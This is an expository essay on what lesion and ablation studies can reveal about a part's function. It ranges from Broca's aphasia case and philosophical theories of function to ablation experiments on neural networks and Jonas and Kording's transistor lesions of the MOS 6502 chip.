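# Lesion studies and what they can show about the function of a part

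## What is a lesion study, and what is meant by the function of a part?

In a lesion study, researchers try to find out what a part of a system does by looking at what goes wrong when that part is missing or no longer works. Physiologists and neurologists have used such studies since the early nineteenth century, and *Advances in lesion methods* (2025), a Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium, still places them at the foundation of cognitive neuroscience. More recently, researchers have applied the method to artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind image recognition and language models. In all these settings, they have to infer what a part does from what fails without it, which is harder than it looks.

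### Broca's patient

The best-known inference of this kind dates from April 1861, when a fifty-year-old man named Leborgne entered Paul Broca's surgical ward at the Bicêtre hospital in Paris with a gangrenous infection of the right leg. Leborgne had lived at Bicêtre for twenty-one years, and had answered nearly every question in that time with a gesture and the syllable "tan", usually said twice. He understood almost everything he was told. He could read the time off a watch, and when Broca asked how long he had been in the hospital, he opened his hand four times and then held up one finger. He could move his tongue freely in every direction. Broca used the name aphemia for this loss of articulate speech in people who still understand language and can move the muscles of speech. Leborgne died on 17 April, and the autopsy showed a cavity the size of a hen's egg in the left side of his brain.

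In its usual compressed form, the argument that Broca drew from the case runs:

1. Leborgne could not speak, although he understood speech and could move his tongue and lips.
2. Disease had destroyed a region of his left frontal lobe.
3. Therefore that region produces speech.

Broca's own version was longer and more careful. The second premise took him several pages, because the damage went well beyond one region. The cavity included the insula, a strip of the temporal lobe, part of the striate body (a deep structure that Broca took to control movement) and the back halves of two frontal convolutions, or folds. The whole brain weighed 987 grams, nearly 400 below the average for a man of that age. To decide which damage had cost Leborgne his speech, Broca compared the state of the tissue with the history of the illness. The frontal lobe, and above all its third convolution, had lost the most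 substance, so Broca inferred that the disease had probably begun there. Leborgne had spent ten years with no symptom except the loss of speech before his right arm began to weaken, and Broca attributed the paralysis to the later spread into the striate body. On this account, the damage was still confined to the frontal lobe during those ten years. The reconstruction is plausible but uncertain, because Broca left the deep parts of the brain largely unexamined in order to preserve the specimen. Later imaging partly vindicated him, according to *Broca's aphasiacs* (2009).

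To reach the conclusion, Broca needed a further premise, which he stated. If the lesions that abolish speech were always in the same convolution, he wrote, one could hardly deny that this convolution is the seat of the faculty. He added that lesions scattered over any part of the brain would mean that speech had no seat, and that lesions confined to one lobe but not to one convolution would mean that faculties have their seats only in broad regions. Because he had so few well-described cases, he called the frontal lobe's role "extremely probable" and the third convolution's merely possible. In his first short notice of the case, *Loss of Speech, Chronic Softening and Partial Destruction*, Broca had claimed only that the frontal lesion caused the loss of speech.

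Other physicians at the time disputed the theory, citing patients with deep frontal damage who had talked until the day they died. Broca's colleague Auburtin replied that the damage in those patients must have missed the relevant part, and that only the destruction of every frontal convolution on both sides would make a fair test. He may have been right, but almost no patient could ever meet that condition. He did risk being proved wrong when he promised to give up the theory if anyone showed him a clear case of aphemia with intact frontal lobes, and when he examined Leborgne and predicted frontal damage before the autopsy.

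### Forms of the method

A lesion is damage to a part of a system, or the removal of that part, by accident or by experiment. Ablation is deliberate removal. A deficit is the loss of performance measured afterwards. It can be difficult to measure. Broca could not determine the state of his patient Leborgne's intelligence exactly, because Leborgne could not speak and his paralysed right hand prevented him from writing.

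Most human lesions arise by accident, through strokes, tumours and wounds. *Studying the brain 1. Lesion and stimulation studies*, a set of lecture slides from UC San Diego, gives an example from the Russo-Japanese War. Russian troops had a new high-velocity rifle whose bullets passed through the skull without shattering. Tatsuji Inouye, an ophthalmologist who assessed the pensions of wounded Japanese soldiers, could therefore trace each bullet's path from its entry and exit wounds. In 29 patients, he matched the damaged area with the part of the visual field in which the man was blind, and used the results to map the visual field on the cortex. Other lesions result from surgery. Brenda Milner and colleagues studied the patient known as H.M. after surgeons had removed tissue from his medial temporal lobe, chiefly the hippocampus, and found that he had great difficulty forming new memories.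 *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers inferred from this that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in acquiring new memories.

Researchers who study stroke patients don't choose where the damage occurs and haven't tested the patients beforehand. Genon and colleagues call the approach quasi-experimental because an earlier, unnoticed stroke or an existing impairment might account for some of the deficit. In animal studies, the experimenter chooses the site. In the early nineteenth century, Pierre Flourens cut away slices of animals' cerebral hemispheres and reported that intelligence declined with the amount of tissue he removed, but that no particular slice abolished a particular faculty. Later surgeons made finer cuts and found specific deficits, although they disagreed about which areas were responsible. Hermann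 Munk blinded animals by removing parts of the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. David Ferrier found that occipital lesions left sight intact and that damage to the angular gyrus, further forward, destroyed it. The UC San Diego slides support Munk's view, on the grounds that Ferrier probably cut into the pathways beneath the angular gyrus and left much of the occipital lobe in place. According to the slides, this assessment became possible only after most researchers had already accepted Munk's view.

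Experimenters can also inject a toxin that kills nerve cells at the chosen spot, or temporarily silence a region with cold or a drug. The nearest equivalent in healthy people is transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic pulse through the skull briefly disturbs the activity beneath it. Genon and colleagues describe the result as a virtual lesion. The method allows a real experiment on a human brain, but it is poorly focused and can target only some regions.

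### Single and double dissociations

A deficit on one test is hard to interpret, because the patient may fail every other test too. Researchers therefore look for differences between tasks. In a single dissociation, a lesion impairs one task and spares another, as Leborgne's impaired his speech and spared his understanding. Broca drew the strong conclusion from this contrast that a faculty that "can perish alone" is independent of all the others.

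A thought experiment from the UC San Diego slides shows how inferring a part's function from the effects of removing it can go wrong. Someone removes a part from a car and finds that the car still drives forward but no longer reverses. This is a valid single dissociation, but the part was not a "reverse engine", because the car has only one engine, which drives it in both directions. The missing part may have been a control, or a link between the engine and the wheels.

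Another weakness of a single dissociation is that the lost task may simply have been the harder of the two. In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term double dissociation for a pattern that seems to rule this out, in which one lesion impairs task A and spares task B, while a different lesion impairs B and spares A. The standard example compares patients like Leborgne with the German physician Carl Wernicke's patients, who spoke fluently but in a jumble and could not understand what others said. The contrast is not entirely clean, because patients of Broca's type also have some trouble with comprehension. Researchers also dispute whether even a clean double dissociation proves that two abilities have separate mechanisms.

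### Dependence, causal role and purpose

Even if speech fails whenever disease destroys the third frontal convolution, it is still unclear what the convolution does, as Broca recognized. He thought it might hold a memory of the movements that make up words, in which case the loss was intellectual. Or it might coordinate very fine muscular movements, in which case aphemia resembled locomotor ataxia, a disorder whose sufferers can raise a hand but cannot pick up a small object. He preferred the first idea but did not commit himself to it. By the 1970s, when the deficit had been on record for more than a century, researchers were still revising their account of the region's function and were describing it as a centre for syntax.

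Much of the difficulty comes from the word "function", which covers at least three different claims. Philosophers usually use the heart as their example. Stopping an animal's heart ends both the circulation of its blood and the thudding in its chest.

The weakest claim is that a behaviour depends on a part, meaning that the behaviour changes when the part is removed, given the rest of the system and the test as they are. Circulation and the sound of the heartbeat both depend on the heart in this sense. An experimenter who could measure only the sound would find that it stopped when the heart was removed, and might well conclude from accurate data that the heart's function is to make that sound. According to Fellows (2012), in *Group studies in experimental neuropsychology*, lesion research can establish that a region is necessary for a behaviour, and this result then supports a separate inference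 about the region's role in a cognitive process.

Some philosophers have deliberately defined function in terms of dependence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* presents Ernest Nagel's account, on which "the heart has the function of pumping blood" means that organisms with a circulation pump blood only if they have a heart. Cummins (1975) gave counterexamples in *Functional Analysis*. Artificial pumps can keep blood moving, so the heart is not strictly necessary. Restricting the claim to normal, unoperated animals would deal with the pumps but not with kidneys. A person's left kidney clears waste from the blood, yet a healthy person who loses it can still clear the waste with the right one. Nagel's defender could answer that the function belongs to the pair and not to either kidney alone. Cummins replies that scientists who had discovered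 only the left kidney would then have been wrong in everything they said about its function, which is hard to believe. The example matters for lesion studies because a researcher who removed one kidney and tested the blood might find no deficit.

Cummins's own proposal was to define function by causal role. A part *x* has the function of doing *F* in a system *s*, relative to an analysis *A* of the system's capacity to do *G*, when two conditions hold:

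- *x* is capable of doing *F* in *s*;
- *A* adequately explains how *s* does *G*, in part by appeal to *x*'s capacity to do *F*.

He uses an assembly line as his model. The line can produce a car because each worker can do some simpler job and the jobs are done in a certain order. Each worker has many abilities, and his function is the one that helps explain how the line can produce a car. Similarly, the heart functions as a pump because we can't explain how the body transports food and oxygen without mentioning pumping.

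One could also say that the body has a capacity to make circulatory noise, and that the heart contributes the beat. Cummins admitted that every statement in such an analysis would be true, but objected that it explains very little. An analysis is worth having to the extent that the parts do something simpler than the whole and different in kind from it, so that the way they are organised explains what the whole does. Breaking a noise down into smaller noises hardly does this. He allowed that how much an analysis explains is a matter of degree, and that "noise-maker" might be the right description of the heart in an analysis of some psychological effect of heartbeats. So a causal role is always relative to some capacity that the investigator wants to explain. This is probably an advantage here, since anyone who claims to have found a part's function must say what the part is supposed to help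 explain.

Purpose concerns why a part is there. Larry Wright's 1973 paper *Functions* argued that a part's function is the effect that accounts for its presence. For example, hearts exist because they pump blood, not because they thud. Cummins thought that this kind of explanation works only for things someone made deliberately, since what a heart does cannot be among the causes of its own existence. Defenders of the selected effects account, as The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* calls it, reply that the pumping of earlier hearts kept earlier animals alive to reproduce, and so helped to bring about today's hearts. This seems a good answer for hearts, but it relies on facts about ancestors, which removing a heart from a living animal does not reveal.

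Causal role and purpose can also exist without each other. Cummins imagines a slab of stone that falls from a ruined building, sticks upright in a mosaic, and serves the local people as a sundial for centuries. The slab has a role in their timekeeping, although nobody put it there for that. Conversely, a device designed to prevent accidents may be incapable of preventing any. Lesion studies bear most directly on causal role, so "function" is best kept for that meaning.

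Even then, researchers may credit a part with many functions. Genon and colleagues count well over a dozen for the hippocampus, including episodic memory, spatial navigation, novelty detection and imagining scenes. They distinguish these "behavioural functions", which take their names from psychology, from the "operation-function", the computation that the region performs and that presumably underlies all of them. A lesion study adds to the list of behavioural functions, but most people who ask what a part does want to know its operation-function.

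### From brains to networks

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. These scores, called logits, are then converted into probabilities. Most language models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. At each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Two kinds of unit, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, add their outputs to this list, and later units take the running sum as input. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current position, while an MLP layer transforms the information at each position separately. To ablate a head or an MLP layer, a researcher replaces its output with a value that carries no information about the input, such as zero, and runs the rest of the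 model as usual.

The method understandably appealed to people who study artificial neural networks. They can remove any part exactly, without damaging its neighbours. Each removal takes little more computation than running the program again, so they can test thousands of parts on the same questions. They can also undo a removal by reloading the original network from a file. Broca, by contrast, had one patient, whom he met in the last week of the patient's life. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) gave another reason to borrow from neuroscience. They argued that networks had grown too large for anyone to explain their behaviour from the workings of single units, and that neuroscientists had decades of practice with such systems.

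One of their experiments is a simple example of the method. They trained a small network, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, to recognise handwritten digits, and it classified 94.6 per cent of 10,000 test images correctly. They then removed single units by setting all of a unit's incoming weights to zero, and retested the network on the same images. Removing unit 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and the network could no longer recognise most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Removing unit 6 lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. Removing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but made the network slightly better at recognising 5s. Removing unit 19 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, with a far larger drop for 1s than for any other digit.

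Meyes and colleagues measured a dependence between unit 19 and the recognition of 1s. Their network recognized 1s less well, on the images they tested, when the unit was removed. They also wrote that unit 19 seems to represent features distinct to a single class of digit. They may be right, but that is a claim about the unit's causal role, and it requires the same further inference that Broca made from Leborgne's loss of speech to the seat of speech.

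## What does a deficit after removal establish?

The figures that Meyes and colleagues reported for units 12 and 19 are both measurements of the lesion effect. The lesion effect of a part *i* on a task *T* is the performance of the whole system minus its performance without *i*:

*E*(*i*, *T*) = *P*(whole system, *T*) − *P*(system without *i*, *T*)

For unit 12, the effect is 94.6 − 50.1, or 44.5 percentage points. A positive effect is a deficit. An effect of zero means the researcher measured no difference, and a negative effect means the system did better without the part, as the network did on 5s after unit 3 was removed.

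Researchers who work with animals or networks can measure both terms. Those who study stroke patients must usually estimate the first term from the scores of comparable people, and any error in that estimate carries over into the effect. Most researchers also damage or silence one element at a time. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* calls this "single-element perturbation analysis" and finds it both in the historical patient cases and in modern experiments that control nerve cells with light or drugs. Formulas for combined lesions also exist, but the simple subtraction already raises enough difficulties.

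### What the number is relative to

The effect of a lesion can change while the part stays exactly the same, so it is not a fixed property of the part, as weight is.

What a deficit establishes depends most obviously on the task. Animals locate a brief sound chiefly by comparing their two ears, since the sound reaches the nearer ear slightly sooner and is slightly louder there. Experiments before Heffner and Masterton's *Contribution of Auditory Cortex to Sound Localization in the Monkey* (1975) had shown that removing the auditory cortex severely and permanently disrupts the ability to locate sounds. Yet animals can still discriminate both cues after the same operation, so the lesion has a much smaller effect on what seems to be the main ingredient of locating a sound than on locating the sound itself.

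The apparent size of a deficit also depends on how it is measured. Suppose that a lesion lowers a patient's accuracy from 99 to 97 per cent at reading words, and from 80 to 76 per cent at naming faces. Naming accuracy fell by twice as many percentage points as reading accuracy, but reading errors tripled while naming errors rose by only a fifth. Both measures are valid, so which deficit looks larger depends on which measure the researcher reports. A researcher who counts only correct answers will also miss the deficit in a patient who still gets everything right but takes twice as long.

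The effect of removing a part also depends on the rest of the system. In Cummins's example, losing the left kidney is catastrophic only for someone who has already lost the right one.

Finally, the result depends on how the researcher removes the part and how long afterwards the test takes place. A knife can sever fibres that only pass through a region, as Ferrier's probably did. Cooling leaves the tissue in place, and the experimenter can test the animal within minutes, before it has time to adjust. A patient tested a year after a stroke has had time to recover, practise and find ways round the problem. Vaidya, Pujara and colleagues (2019), in *Lesion Studies in Contemporary Neuroscience*, argue that permanent lesions provide vital data distinct from those of reversible methods. This seems right, since how an animal copes just after losing the use of a region may well differ from how it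 copes in the long run.

### "Necessary"

Researchers who find a deficit often call the region "necessary" for the behaviour. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023), for instance, write in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* that lesion mapping can find regions that are necessary for a cognitive function, not just involved in it. The word is accurate in a narrow sense, but readers can easily take it to mean more.

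Most deficits are partial. Without unit 12, the network still classified half of the images correctly, so the unit was necessary for the network's normal accuracy but not for recognising digits at all. If a behaviour needs a region, destroying that region will disrupt the behaviour, but damage elsewhere may disrupt it too. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, a 2023 review, lists several symptoms that researchers associate with one structure but that also follow damage elsewhere. Amnesia can result from lesions outside the hippocampus. Hemichorea, which causes involuntary jerking on one side of the body, can result from lesions outside the subthalamic nucleus, the small, deep structure neurologists usually associate with it. A doctor therefore can't conclude from a patient's amnesia that the hippocampus is damaged, even though hippocampal damage does cause amnesia.

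A part may be necessary for a behaviour without doing anything that resembles it. The British psychologist Richard Gregory used the example of a radio to make this point.

### Gregory's radio

Gregory first presented the argument at the end of the 1950s, at an early cybernetics meeting at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He repeated it many years later in an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections. If someone takes a part out of a radio, he said, the radio may start to howl, but this doesn't mean that the part was "a suppressor for howling". Removing the part leaves "a modified total system", in which each remaining part works differently because its surroundings have changed. Gregory thought that many neurologists made this mistake when they removed tissue, saw a symptom appear, and concluded that the tissue had been preventing it.

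An amplifier howls when enough of its output leaks back into its input, as happens when someone holds a microphone too close to a loudspeaker. Most amplifiers leak a little, usually too little to matter. Suppose one resistor sets how strongly a stage of the radio amplifies the signal. If removing it makes that stage amplify far more, the leak may be enough to start a howl. The resistor's job was to set the amplification, and removing it caused a howl only because of the leak, which the person who removed it may not know about.

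Engineers fit some components specifically to prevent this kind of feedback. If the missing part was one of those, "howl suppressor" would be a fair description, and Gregory's neurologist would have guessed correctly. But this case supports Gregory's argument more than it weakens it, because the radio howls in the same way whether the missing part set the amplification or blocked the feedback, so the neurologist would have been right only by luck.

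Most deficits are losses, unlike a howl, which is a new behaviour. If removing a part abolishes speech, that part must contribute to speech in a weak sense, but it can do so in very different ways.

### Five roles, one deficit

When the owner of an electric garage door presses a remote control, a radio receiver picks up the signal, a control board starts the motor and the door rises. A button on the wall also starts the motor, without using the radio. Suppose a technician removes one part, tries the door with a brand-new remote, and finds that the door stays shut. The missing part could be any of at least five kinds.

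- The part may perform the step in question. The motor lifts the door, and without it nothing does.
- It may supply power, or some steady baseline, that everything else needs. The power supply does nothing specific to lifting doors.
- It may carry a signal between other parts, like the wire from the receiver to the control board.
- It may restrain a part that would otherwise interfere. On this door, a spring holds a locking bolt clear of the rail. Without the spring, the bolt slides across and jams the door.
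- The system may have needed it only for learning or calibration. Many openers have a "learn" button, which the owner presses once so that the opener will store the code of a new remote. The button plays no part in opening the door after that.

Only the motor opens the door in the sense most people mean when they ask what a part does. But with the new remote, the lesion effect is the same for all five parts, because the door always opens before a part is removed and never afterward.

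The technician can learn more by running more tests. The table shows the results for an old remote, whose code the opener has already stored, and for the wall button.

| Part removed | Role | New remote | Old remote | Wall button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | performs the step | shut | shut | shut |
| Power supply | supplies power | shut | shut | shut |
| Wire from the receiver | carries a signal | shut | shut | opens |
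| Spring on the bolt | restrains another part | shut | shut | shut |
| "Learn" button | needed only for learning | shut | opens | opens |

These tests identify the wire and the learn button, but not the other three parts. To tell those three apart, the technician could check whether the opener's lamp still lights, which requires power, and listen for a motor straining against the bolt.

The learn button also shows why the timing of a removal matters. If the technician removes it from an opener that has worked for years and tests the door only with the old remote, he will find no deficit. If the button is missing from the start, no remote will ever work. Patient H.M.'s main deficit was comparable, since it concerned memories he tried to form after his operation. Someone who tested him only on what he had known well before the operation might have badly underestimated how much it had impaired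 him. The comparison shouldn't be extended to the claim that the hippocampus matters only for learning, which is much less clear.

### Why the inference needs a theory

It is possible to state exactly how little the first test tells the technician. For any two roles A and B, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(A | deficit) / P(B | deficit) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(deficit | A) / P(deficit | B)]

The left-hand side is how much more likely A is than B once the technician has seen the deficit, and the first ratio on the right is how much more likely it was beforehand. If the deficit is certain under both roles, the last ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The deficit is evidence against the part being idle, but a technician who started out thinking the part was as likely to be a wire as a motor should still think so.

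To change the odds between the candidate roles, the technician needs an observation that those roles predict differently. The wall button provides one, but only someone who knows roughly how the opener is built would think of using it or know what to conclude when the door opened. The technician therefore needs a theory of the system both to list the roles the part might have and to predict what else should happen under each. Gregory's positive claim was that getting from the effect of removing a part to the part's function requires at least a general idea of how the machine works.

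Heffner and Masterton's problem has this structure. They already had a partial theory of how animals locate sounds, in which a group of cells in the brainstem, the superior olivary complex, probably analyses the two cues. That theory and the finding that animals can still discriminate the cues after the operation count against the obvious reading, that the cortex is where the brain compares input from the two ears. They leave open what the cortex does contribute. Without the theory, Heffner and Masterton would have had no particular reason to doubt the obvious reading. They asked what the basis of the deficit was, and considered the possibility that it was not sensory.

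Researchers need a theory to interpret lesions, even though lesions are among their main sources of evidence for theories of the brain. They could probably get started because the theory can be rough at first and improve along with the evidence, as theories elsewhere in science do. Gregory thought lesions had taught neurologists something. He accepted in the interview that one can say vision is here and memory is there, and that "very, very broadly" this is correct. But he objected to attempts to deduce what each small piece of the brain does by removing it.

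Gregory wanted more analysis of the brain, of the kind that engineers do, although the phrase "a modified total system" may wrongly suggest that he thought the brain works as an indivisible whole. In *The brain as an engineering problem* (Gregory, 1961), he criticised biologists who explained living things by a special vital force, on the grounds that such terms provide no picture of what is going on and allow no predictions. He criticised the Gestalt psychologists nearly as strongly, because he thought their insistence on the special nature of "organic unities" amounted to a warning against further analysis. The brain is harder to analyse in this way, however, because engineers can usually get a circuit diagram and brain researchers have no equivalent.

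### What lesions offer that recordings do not

Neuroscientists who defend lesion studies are mostly addressing a different question, whether lesions are better evidence than recordings of brain activity. They are thinking above all of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen while a person performs a task. They have a strong case that lesions are better evidence than such recordings.

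The lamp on the garage door opener comes on every time the door moves. Someone who could only record activity in the various parts would find a perfect correlation between the lamp and the door, and might conclude that the lamp helped to open it. Unscrewing the bulb would show that the door opens without it. Fellows notes that damage to a brain region provides evidence about causes, while most other methods of relating brain to behaviour provide correlations. *Methods matter*, a primer on ways of disabling parts of animals' brains, describes how researchers typically find first that activity in a region changes along with a behaviour, and then interfere with the region to find out whether the behaviour depends on it.

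*The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* goes further, claiming that no other method usable across the whole brain has comparable inferential power. It adds that the stronger evidence doesn't always prevail, because imaging studies are much easier to run. Imagers therefore tend to reach a new question sooner and in greater numbers, and the volume of their papers shapes what the field believes. In *Human Lesion Studies in the 21st Century*, Adolphs (2016) responds to this imbalance by calling for more investment in modern lesion mapping, both as a complement to fMRI and as groundwork for future techniques that could manipulate human brain function experimentally.

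These arguments show that a lesion, unlike a recording alone, can establish dependence, meaning that a behaviour changes when a region is lost. They give much less support to claims about the region's causal role, and none to claims about its purpose. Imaging faces what Gregory called "the same sort of problem", because someone who sees a region become active still has to work out how that activity relates to what the whole brain is doing.

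Knowing that a function depends on a part is still very useful, and for a doctor it may be most of what matters. Siddiqi (2022) describes a "causality gap" in human neuroscience: a treatment that targets a mere correlate of a symptom could improve the symptom, worsen it or do nothing. Lesion and stimulation studies helped close this gap for Parkinson's disease and contributed to the development of deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that deliver current to a chosen site. Such a treatment can work before anyone can satisfactorily explain what the tissue at that site normally computes.

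Evidence that an ability depends on a region can also help test theories. Vaidya and colleagues argue that lesion studies are essential to the rigorous assessment of neuroscience theories, which is compatible with what Gregory said. He denied that one can infer a theory from a lesion, but he had no reason to deny that a lesion can count against an existing theory. If a theory implies that a region is indispensable to some ability, and people who have lost the whole region perform normally on a good test of that ability, then either the theory is wrong or another part of the brain has taken over, and the theory's defenders have to show which part.

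## What did removing single transistors from a known chip show?

Engineers know how radios work, so Gregory could explain why removing a part from one misleads people. Nobody knows how a brain works in that sense, so a neurologist who draws the wrong conclusion from a lesion may never find out. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by running lesion experiments on a computer chip, the MOS 6502, which was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineering students learn how processors of this kind work, so Jonas and Kording could compare what the lesions suggested with how the chip actually works.

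### The experiment

A transistor in such a chip acts as a switch. The voltage at its input determines whether current can pass between its other two terminals. A few transistors make a logic gate, and gates combine into larger units such as adders, which add binary numbers, and registers, which store them. An earlier project, Visual6502, had stripped the casing from the chip, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. A simulation based on those connections was accurate enough to run old video games.

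Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

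(The published counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be off by one.)

Removing any one of the 186 transistors in the second row produces a clean single dissociation, in which the chip loses one game and keeps the other two. A neuropsychologist would value finding a patient with such a selective deficit. Jonas and Kording suggested that there might be a Donkey Kong transistor or a Space Invaders transistor.

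Jonas and Kording called this finding "grossly misleading". Engineers designed the 6502 in the mid-1970s, before any of the three games existed, so no transistor's purpose can be to run Donkey Kong. Nor is that any transistor's causal role, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that any program can use.

A transistor with a general job can matter to only one game because each game starts up with a different selection of instructions, applied to different numbers. If only one of the three start-up routines needs a particular transistor, disabling that transistor will stop only that game. A different set of games could therefore give the same transistor a different label. The simulator came with a fourth game, Asteroids, which Jonas and Kording left out because it did not reliably produce a picture. If they had included it, disabling some of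 the "Donkey Kong transistors" might have stopped Asteroids as well, and some of the 1,565 transistors whose removal appeared harmless might have become "Asteroids transistors".

In its 2016 preprint, *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* said that one might take these transistors to be "uniquely responsible" for a game. The journal version changed this to "uniquely necessary", which suggests some thought about how to state the tempting conclusion. The later phrase describes a dependence and is true if one considers only the three games tested, while the earlier one sounds like a false claim about what the transistor does.

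Two details of the method also limit what the counts mean. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor's input high, which left it permanently switched on rather than removing it. Some transistors on the chip connect a register to wires that other parts share, and one of these, if stuck on, could let its register interfere with other parts' signals. So some of the 1,560 lesions that stopped every game may have done so by disrupting other parts, as the missing spring jammed the garage door. The test was also crude. A damaged chip that drew the first frame of Pitfall and then miscounted the score would have passed, so "no effect" doesn't mean that a transistor was idle.

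### Two carry wires

The same mistake is easier to follow in a machine small enough to work through by hand. One example is a circuit that adds three-digit binary numbers. The digits stand for fours, twos and ones, so 1 is 001, 2 is 010, 3 is 011 and 4 is 100. When a column adds up to two or more, the circuit carries a 1 into the next column, as people do in ordinary arithmetic when a column reaches ten. One wire carries from the ones to the twos, and an identical wire carries from the twos to the fours. A cut wire always delivers 0.

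To add 1 and 1, the circuit puts 0 in the ones column and carries a 1 along the first wire to the twos column, which gives 010, or 2. Cutting the first wire stops the carried 1 from arriving, so the answer is 000. Cutting the second wire makes no difference, because this sum doesn't use it. Adding 2 and 2 involves the same steps one column over, so cutting the second wire changes the answer from 4 to 0 and cutting the first has no effect.

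| Sum | Intact | Ones-to-twos wire cut | Twos-to-fours wire cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 + 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 + 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both wires do the same job, which is to pass a 1 to the next column when the previous one overflows, and they differ only in position. But a researcher who had tried only the first two sums would have a perfect double dissociation, and might report that the adder has a "1 + 1 part" and a "2 + 2 part".

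The other two sums are harder to explain with his theory. Adding 3 and 1 needs both wires, because the carry out of the ones column makes the twos column carry too. Without the first wire the answer is 2, and without the second it is 0. He could perhaps say that 3 + 1 is a complex task that draws on both of his specialised parts. Adding 4 and 1 needs neither wire, so he might conclude that some third part handles it.

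More testing would help him, as long as he looked at the wrong answers and didn't just count them. The adder can correctly handle the 36 sums of two numbers from 0 to 7 that come to 7 or less. Cutting the first wire makes six of them wrong, those where both numbers are odd, and each answer is exactly 2 too low. Cutting the second also makes six wrong, and each answer is 4 too low. Someone who knows binary arithmetic will see a lost carry in this pattern almost at once, but anyone else will have two lists of six sums, overlapping in three, and no obvious reason why those sums belong together.

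A start-up routine includes a long series of such small operations. If Donkey Kong's routine included 1 + 1 but never 2 + 2, and Pitfall's included 2 + 2 but never 1 + 1, the first wire would look like a Donkey Kong part and the second like a Pitfall part. Jonas and Kording recorded only whether a frame appeared, so their data could not show an error like "2 too low", which could reveal what the wire does.

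### Lazebnik's radio

Yuri Lazebnik's satire *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002) inspired Jonas and Kording. Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, and he was troubled that it seemed to become harder to understand while his field published about 10,000 papers a year. His mathematics teacher at school had recommended testing an approach on a problem with a known solution. So he imagined biologists trying to repair his wife's broken transistor radio, which had about a hundred components, knowing only that the box was supposed to play music.

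His biologists get a grant to buy a large supply of identical working radios. They sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios from close range and study the ones that malfunction. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose loss stops the music. The wire is the only link to a long extendable object, which the field names the Most Important Component. A graduate student in another laboratory finds a graphite object that the radio needs, proves that it works without the long one, and names it the Really Important Component. The two camps fight, because some radios need one object and some apparently identical radios need the other. Someone eventually finds a switch that determines which of them matters.

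The objects are presumably two aerials for different wavebands. Every lesion result in the story is accurate, and each aerial is necessary when the switch is set to its waveband. The biologists wrongly treat importance as a property of the aerial alone.

Lazebnik allowed that their catalogue would sometimes help. If one component has burnt out, replacing it will probably fix the radio. But a radio can also fail because several undamaged components are badly tuned, and then he thought the biologists would need a great deal of luck. He blamed their language more than their experiments. Engineers have circuit diagrams with fixed rules and quantities, whereas biologists draw arrows around a favourite protein. (His own radio stayed broken, he noted, partly because its diagram was lost.)

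Jonas and Kording had real data from a machine that computes, whereas nobody shot any radios for Lazebnik's argument, and a sceptic could fairly reply that he had invented the results to suit his conclusion. Jonas and Kording also disabled every transistor they had mapped, so their data were complete in that respect. This matters because a researcher who finds a puzzling lesion result may hope that lesions to all the other parts will explain it. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* treats the chip study as evidence against that hope, at least when researchers disable parts one at a time.

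The chip study also tested several behaviours, unlike the radio example. Checking only whether a radio plays can identify important parts, but it can't easily suggest that a part is specialised. Comparing tasks on the chip made 186 transistors seem specialised, but none of them was specialised for a game.

### Is a chip too unlike a brain?

Jonas described the reactions in a public question-and-answer session, *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017). They ranged from colleagues saying they had thought of doing the experiment years before to the criticism that he had only shown himself to be "a bad experimentalist". In an essay that Improbable Research excerpted in *How well scientists understand how to figure out how the brain works…*, one cognitive neuroscientist wrote that the findings would not necessarily surprise a chip designer but were humbling for a neuroscientist.

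Many of the objections concern the differences between chips and brains. Brains have redundancy, so one part can often cover for another, and plasticity, so they reorganise after damage. The 6502 has no plasticity, and a single bad transistor frequently stops it altogether. Jonas and Kording accept this and advise scepticism about generalising from processors to brains. But most of the differences should have made their task easier. Their chip had one type of transistor and behaved exactly the same way every time, and they could disable any transistor without touching its neighbours. In the question-and-answer session, Jonas called plasticity and recovery the biggest problem in lesioning complex organisms. When a brain compensates for a missing part, the experimenter has another way to misjudge what that part did.

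This reply seems right about plasticity, but it doesn't cover every difference. Jonas and Kording say that a large mammalian brain has far more functional specialisation than the processor. If so, a selective deficit in a person may be better evidence of a specialised part than a selective deficit in the chip. Lazebnik argued that a method that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complex one. That is a reasonable presumption, but a complex system with well-separated parts could be an exception. The chip study is a counterexample to the rule that a part whose loss abolishes only one behaviour must be specialised for that behaviour. Given these differences, it can't show that any particular conclusion about the brain is false, but anyone who relies on the rule for brains now needs an independent reason to think it works there.

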